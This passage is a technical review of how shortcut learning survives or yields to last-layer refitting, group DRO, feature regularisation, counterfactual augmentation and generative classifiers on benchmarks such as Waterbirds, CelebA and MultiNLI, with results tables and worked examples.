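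A large ConvNeXt, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the usual one, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and refitting. Another large ConvNeXt, pretrained only on the bigger version, reached 94% on Waterbirds with refitting alone. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting raised this only to 94.3%. The bigger ImageNet includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

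MultiNLI is a better test because the pretrained features are far from sufficient. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after refitting, for BERT and the newer DeBERTa:

| Network | Pretrained only | After ERM on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 |

Guessing among the three answers would score 33%, so BERT learned nearly all of its usable features for this task while training on it. ERM and early-stopped group DRO still scored within a point of each other after refitting. This is probably the strongest evidence in the comparison that group DRO doesn't improve a pretrained network's core features, since on Waterbirds the network had little left to learn.

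Training length mattered much less than pretraining. Five epochs of ERM were enough to reach nearly the best accuracy after refitting on every dataset. Further training did not reduce that accuracy, even where it lowered the original network's worst-group accuracy. Similarly, on CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards.

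### When ordinary training spoils the core feature

Refitting works less well if the core feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this in a two-layer linear network with squared loss. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ be the noise variances of the two features as predictors of the label. Training gives the core feature the share

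$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

and the spurious feature the rest. The simplest case is a network that has compressed both into a single number. Once the spurious feature no longer follows the label, a new last layer has to multiply this number by about $1/\alpha$ to restore the core signal, which amplifies the spurious noise too. If the core signal is strong, the resulting error is

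$$1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

times the lowest possible one. That is 1.25 times if the core variance is a quarter of the spurious one, but 5 times if it is four times as large. For wider networks, Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper bound after long training when the core feature is the less noisy one. When it is the noisier one, they prove a lower bound that also grows with the ratio of the variances, though by an amount that depends on the learned features.

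They tested this by flipping labels in Waterbirds so that a chosen share of birds had the wrong label, while the background still disagreed with the label in 5% of images. They refitted the last layer on held-out data with the same label noise and tested it on correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worse of the two backgrounds, which is an easier measure than the usual one over four groups:

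| Wrong bird labels | Pretrained only | ERM | Just Train Twice | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 78.6 | 92.4 |

ERM training improves the pretrained features when the bird is a more reliable clue than the background, and makes them worse when the background is more reliable. The crossover was close to 5% noise, as predicted. The results matched the prediction less closely on CelebA, where training still helped slightly at 10% noise even though the spurious noise was only 6%.

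Reweighting with Just Train Twice clearly changed the network's features, in this case for the worse. The errors it upweights include many mislabelled birds. With 10% of labels wrong, the refitted layer scored 78.6%, while always answering "landbird" would score about 77.8%, so the features apparently retained little usable information about birds.

Freeze then Train protects the pretrained features and does no balancing. It finds the main directions of variation in the pretrained features without using labels, keeps a quarter of the final features fixed to these directions, and trains the rest by ERM. A later refit can then use the fixed features if training on the labels has made the others unreliable.

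Ye and colleagues also compared ERM with group DRO on three datasets, each with images from four domains (styles or sources). They trained on three domains and refitted on the fourth. Group DRO's features were better by 1.3 points on PACS, 2.0 on Office-Home and 0.2 on VLCS. The gains are small and the datasets have no planted shortcut, but the results suggest that group DRO's objective can improve features slightly. Invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to learn features that support the same last layer in every training domain, was 19 to 28 points worse than ERM, so refitting can reveal damaged features.

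Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for remaining reliance on a shortcut in photographs of skin lesions. In training, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones do. The held-out data include malignant images onto which they pasted patches. Accuracy in per cent was:

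| Group | ERM | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After refitting, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. It's also unclear how much the ERM network relied on the patch. Pasting one onto a malignant lesion should have made the network more likely to predict "benign", but accuracy was the same with and without it. Part of the gain may come from balancing the classes, since only 12% of the training images were malignant.

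Le and colleagues' examination of individual units is more informative. Some units responded only to the lesion. Others responded only to the patch or to irrelevant areas, and refitting set the weights of many of these to zero. Mixed units responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. If a patch adds a fixed amount to a unit's response, a linear layer can subtract that amount using other units that detect the patch separately. But if a unit stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch is present, the layer can't recover the lesion signal unless another unit carries it. Le and colleagues chose the units by hand and warn that the activation maps used to examine them may be inaccurate, so these examples show that mixed units exist but not how common they are. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*,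 group DRO usually did better than refitting, though it also had much more training data.

### Methods that act on the features

Park and colleagues add a penalty on the features to the group DRO loss. They compute the average feature vector of each group. The average difference between backgrounds for the same kind of bird gives a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the average difference between birds on the same background gives a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. For a last layer with a single weight vector $\beta$, the added terms are

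$$\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{core}}\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{core}}}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}$$

where $\|\beta\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score and the constants $\lambda$ set the strength of each term. The fractions measure how many standard deviations the score moves when the background or the bird changes. Call these shifts $s$ and $c$. If the features in each group follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the shortcut is almost perfect in training, the worst-group error is $\Phi\big((s-c)/2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $c=3$, reducing $s$ from 2 to 0 lowers the error from 31% to 7%.

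On Waterbirds, the method reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the group DRO result that Park and colleagues cite. However, Izmailov and colleagues reached 90.7% with early-stopped group DRO and the same type of network. The advantage is more convincing under extreme conditions. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.0%, and with one group missing from training altogether it rose from 44.1% to 59.6%. (A quarter of the labels in these data are wrong, so the best possible score is about 75%.)

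Embedding regularisation doesn't force the network to remove the background from its features, because the last layer alone can make the spurious term zero by keeping $\beta$ at right angles to $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The features probably did change, though, since the gradient reaches the earlier layers and the two backgrounds mix within each kind of bird in the t-SNE plot. Training a linear layer to predict the background from the features would measure by how much. *BiasFlow* also regularises the feature extractor through the group centres, and notes that earlier methods tried to align features or erase unwanted ones.

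### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

When a pretrained network is fine-tuned, group weights and group DRO mostly change how it uses its core features, and improve those features at most slightly. This conclusion also holds on MultiNLI, where the network has to learn most of its features during fine-tuning. The conclusion holds less well when many labels are wrong, because methods that upweight errors can then damage features learned in pretraining.

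These studies don't include the equivalent comparison for networks trained from scratch, because Izmailov and colleagues and Ye and colleagues started all their group DRO runs from pretrained parameters. Without pretraining, the starting point is much worse. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI from random parameters by ERM, refitting gave a worst-group accuracy of only 45.4%, while a linear layer could detect negation words with 94.9% accuracy. Such a network has learned the spurious feature very well and the core feature badly, so balancing has much more room to change what it learns. The analysis of the XOR model suggests that balancing could change the learned features if it starts early, but confirming this would require refitting and comparing networks trained from scratch with and without group weights.

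## When does the shortcut survive balancing?

Balancing often fails when the training data contain very few minority examples. In their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender trained networks on data with eight images in each minority group, then tried to correct the networks. Group DRO left worst-group accuracy below 60% on seven of nine datasets, and DFR usually did worse.

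### Eight minority images

The study uses five image collections, each with two classes and one known spurious feature:

- **Squares** consists of synthetic images of a small red square. The label is whether the square is dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling** has a watermark on every photograph, and its opacity is the spurious feature.
- **CelebA Blond** uses gender, as in the usual benchmark.
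- **Camelyon17** consists of microscope images of healthy or cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
- **Follicles** consists of ovarian follicles at an early or a later stage. Their size is the spurious feature.

The first four datasets come in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of each class, so both classes have a minority group. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and only the other has a minority group. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

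Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per dataset from random parameters by ERM, then applied every method to that same network. Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested methods based on explanations of a network's predictions. One of these, RR-ClArC, estimates the direction $v$ in which a layer's features $a$ change with the spurious feature. It then adds a penalty on how much the network's output $f$ responds to that direction:

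$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new minority examples:

1. A generative model makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's prediction flips.
2. A teacher decides which class the changed image belongs to.
3. If the teacher still gives the original label, the change affected something other than the core feature. The new image joins the training set with its original label.
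4. The network's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

Each cell gives average test accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
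| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
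| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

On symmetric Squares, the original network misclassified nearly all new minority images, and after group DRO it misclassified about half. However, average accuracy rose by only ten points. Since no group scored below 50.3%, the two majority groups averaged at most 72%, down from almost 100%. Group DRO weakened the shortcut here, but the network still did not use the square reliably.

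Group DRO beat DFR in worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine datasets, but in average group accuracy on only five. Across all nine, average group accuracy rose by about 4 points with DFR, 7 with group DRO, 14 with RR-ClArC and 19 with CFKD. The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Each dataset had only one original network, so differences of a few points mean little.

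### What scarcity does to each method

DFR had no held-out images in this study. It retrained the last layer on 32 training images, eight from each group, most of which the network already classified correctly. The loss was close to zero, so the layer barely changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network had fitted only 81.6% of them, DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points.

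Delzer and Bender also suggest that simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which DFR doesn't retrain, but the CFKD result on Squares counts against this. CFKD also changed only the last layer of the same network, yet it reached 94.5%. The network's features must therefore have contained the brightness of the square. The shortcut survived in DFR's decision rule because DFR lacked new minority images.

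Group DRO can change every layer, but it relied on the same few minority images. Like DFR, it also started from a network that had usually fitted those images already, so the experiment provides little evidence about using group DRO from the start of training. RR-ClArC depends on a direction estimated from very few minority images, and small changes to its settings had large effects.

Having so few minority images also makes it hard to choose settings. A network that gets half of new minority images right has a one-in-four chance of getting both minority validation images right, so about five of 20 such networks would appear perfect on the minority. A network with 90% accuracy on the minority has a 19% chance of getting at least one of the two wrong. This matters most for methods with many settings to tune, such as RR-ClArC. Group DRO and DFR have fewer, which may be why group DRO's gains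 were fairly consistent.

### A shortcut that nobody labelled

Balancing removes only the correlations that the group labels describe. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the parts of each image the network had used, but some clusters reflected unexpected features. In CelebA Blond, they reflected background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, they reflected a black bar that covered part of a few images, all of healthy tissue from one hospital.

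Such a coincidence is likely when a group is tiny. That hospital supplied 490 healthy images and 10 cancerous ones. If 2% of its images have a bar, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten cancerous images has one. Upweighting those ten images to balance the hospitals wouldn't help then, because every image with a bar would still be healthy.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. Suppose that a bird's shape indicates the right label in 85% of images, while the background and a watermark each do so in 95%, and that the three err independently. A classifier trained with logistic loss gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, which is $\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.7$ for shape and $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$ for each shortcut. Balancing the background groups sets the background's weight to zero and leaves the other two unchanged:

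| Misleading cue | Share of images | Accuracy before balancing | Accuracy after balancing backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 90.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 85% | 100% |
| Watermark only | 4.75% | 85% | 0% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |

Before balancing, the background and watermark cancelled out when only one of them was misleading, and shape decided the prediction. After balancing, the background no longer offsets the watermark, so a misleading watermark decides the prediction. A researcher who measured only the background groups would see worst-group accuracy rise from 81% to 95%, but would miss the fall from 81% to zero on images with a misleading watermark. Balancing both shortcuts would avoid this, but it requires labels for both, and in a dataset the size of Waterbirds, only about 12 images would have both a misleading background and a misleading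 watermark.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to find several shortcuts in text without human labels. A large language model generates candidate patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that predict a label on two separate parts of the data. It then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. This last step matters because the classifier may not use every pattern that correlates with a label in the data. In MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six.

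Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as groups for DFR. Accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which word overlap between two sentences is misleading. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy matched the 70.1% that DFR reached with human group labels. Both classifiers are small by current standards. Ravuru and Srivastava also used the method to find spurious patterns in data for evaluating reward models, which score the answers of large language models, but they did not test whether a reward model relied on those patterns.

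### Differences within a group

Even when the labelled groups are balanced, the spurious feature can still predict the label. Most group labels are coarse, so the label "dark" can cover backgrounds that are slightly dark and backgrounds that are almost black. Suppose background brightness $b$ ranges from 0 to 1, with density $2(1-b)$ for one class and $2b$ for the other. Splitting at $b=0.5$ predicts the right class 75% of the time. If the classes are then balanced separately among dark and bright backgrounds, the dark-or-bright label predicts nothing, but the first class is still more common in the darker part of each half. A rule that uses the exact brightness is right 67% of the time, so balancing has removed only a third of the shortcut's advantage over guessing.

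Gender in CelebA may raise the same problem, since it shows in many smaller features, such as a beard, make-up or hairstyle. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) argue in *ShortcutProbe* that group labels also miss shortcuts that are hard to name, such as reliance on certain pixels. Their method looks for parts of the feature vector that lead a network to predict the same class for images of different classes. It then retrains the last layer so that these parts alone no longer predict the label. But images of different classes may also share features that are relevant to the class. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird might have a similar beak, so the method could penalise part of the core feature too.

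### A core feature that is always right

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation of memorisation assumed a noisy core feature. But Puli and colleagues showed that, in linear models, a preference for large margins can favour the shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as long as the shortcut is the stronger signal.

The earlier norm calculation shows this with 100 training examples. The core feature always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The spurious feature is $+2$ or $-2$ and has the label's sign in 90 examples. Each example also has a noise vector of squared length 100, almost at right angles to the others. A classifier then needs a squared norm of 0.50 with the core feature alone, 0.49 with the spurious feature alone, and 0.33 with the best mixture. In that mixture, the core feature contributes 0.33 to the score of a new example and the spurious feature contributes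 0.43. The spurious contribution is larger, so with enough noise inputs the classifier gets almost every new minority example wrong, although the core feature alone would get them all right.

Group weights don't change this solution, because it is the maximum-margin classifier. Subsampling to ten majority and ten minority examples reduces the spurious coefficient to zero. Halving the spurious number to $\pm1$ also solves the problem, since the contributions become 0.40 and 0.24. A classifier can therefore still rely on a strong but unreliable signal after upweighting, even when a perfectly reliable one is available.

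Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested a similar case by simulation. The core feature had a standard deviation of only 0.15 around the label, the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time, and there were 1,024 noise inputs. Logistic regression, which approaches the maximum margin on such data, kept substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models how the inputs are distributed within each class, gave that feature almost no weight with as few as 16 examples.

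The difference comes from how linear discriminant analysis sets its weights. If features vary independently within a class, each contributes its squared average divided by its variance. The contribution is $1/0.15^2\approx44$ for the core feature and $0.8^2/0.36\approx1.8$ for the spurious one, whatever the spurious feature's scale. If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 0.15, its contribution drops to 2.8. In that setting, Li and colleagues found that linear discriminant analysis had lower average and minority accuracy than logistic regression. The method favours consistent features, so it helps only when the core feature is consistent.

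### Modelling the input instead of the label

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to deep networks. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, $p(y\mid x)$. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, $p(x\mid y)$, and predicts

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

For images, the classifier is a diffusion model trained to remove noise from a picture given its label. At test time, it adds noise to an image, removes the noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. For text, the classifier is a language model that takes a label followed by a comment, and it predicts the label that makes the comment most probable.

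A background is enough to predict most labels in Waterbirds, but it isn't enough to reconstruct the bird. The model therefore has to learn the core feature as well as the spurious one, without group labels or weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained from scratch, with settings chosen without group labels:

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Class balancing, worst group | Generative, worst group | ERM, average | Generative, average |
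|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 31.6 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |
| FMOW | 27.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |

On Camelyon17, where the test images came from a hospital not included in the training data, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the comparison doesn't include group balancing. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to networks trained from scratch, it did worse than the generative classifier on Waterbirds but better on CelebA. However, the two studies used different models, and DFR had group labels.

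Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the gains from generative classifiers. Larger ordinary image networks did no better than small ones, so size alone isn't the reason. On CivilComments, they trained the same architecture in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it predicted only the label, 35.4% when it also predicted the text without being given the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the text from the label. Learning to model text was therefore not enough by itself. The gradients from majority comments soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, but in the generative one they stayed about as large as those from minority comments.

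To make a prediction, the method must evaluate the input under every possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes an impractical amount of computation for diffusion models. The method also reduced average accuracy on CivilComments by 11 points.

### When imbalance helps

In one family of artificial tasks, balanced data gave the worst results. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on lists of five integers between 0 and 19. The label was whether the sum was even or odd, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was even or odd. They varied the share of training examples in which the two agreed, and tested on lists in which they always disagreed. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs that reached perfect accuracy on this test at some point in training:

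| Network | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

At 50% agreement, the shortcut carries no information about the label, so the two-layer networks that failed at this level did so because they had not learned the rule, rather than because they were relying on the shortcut. An easier version of the task, with integers from 0 to 10, supports this reading, since all ten runs of the two-layer, two-head network succeeded on balanced data.

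Chou and Hoang propose that imbalance helps because the network soon fits the majority, and the minority then dominates the gradient. At 90% agreement, the minority's gradient was on average 17 times as large as the majority's in the two-layer, two-head network. But it was also about 9 times as large in one-layer networks that kept using the shortcut, so a dominant minority gradient isn't enough to make a network abandon it.

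Another possible reason is that the shortcut is part of the rule. Whether the sum is even depends on the largest number and on the sum of the other four. At 90% agreement, the other four add up to an even number in 90% of the examples, so the largest number gives the network a partial answer to build on. This would resemble the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues. It would also explain a result with remainders after division by three, where chance agreement is one third. With the first number as the shortcut, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs at 15% agreement, 0% at 33% and 90% at 50%. Agreement well below chance is also informative, because it makes one answer unlikely. But in the XOR model, the spurious input is separate from the rule and slows learning of the core feature. A background is separate from a bird's shape in the same way, so these results give little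 reason to expect imbalance to help on Waterbirds.

The success rates also include runs that later lost the solution. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head network reached perfect accuracy at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later fell almost to the shortcut's accuracy. The advantage of deeper networks reversed on one of the four main tasks.

Chou and Hoang changed the data and did not test reweighting, subsampling or group DRO. In expectation, full group weights on the 90% data give the same objective as balanced data, so using them from the start could remove the partial answer along with the shortcut. Introducing the weights later might avoid this if the network had already begun to build on the partial answer.
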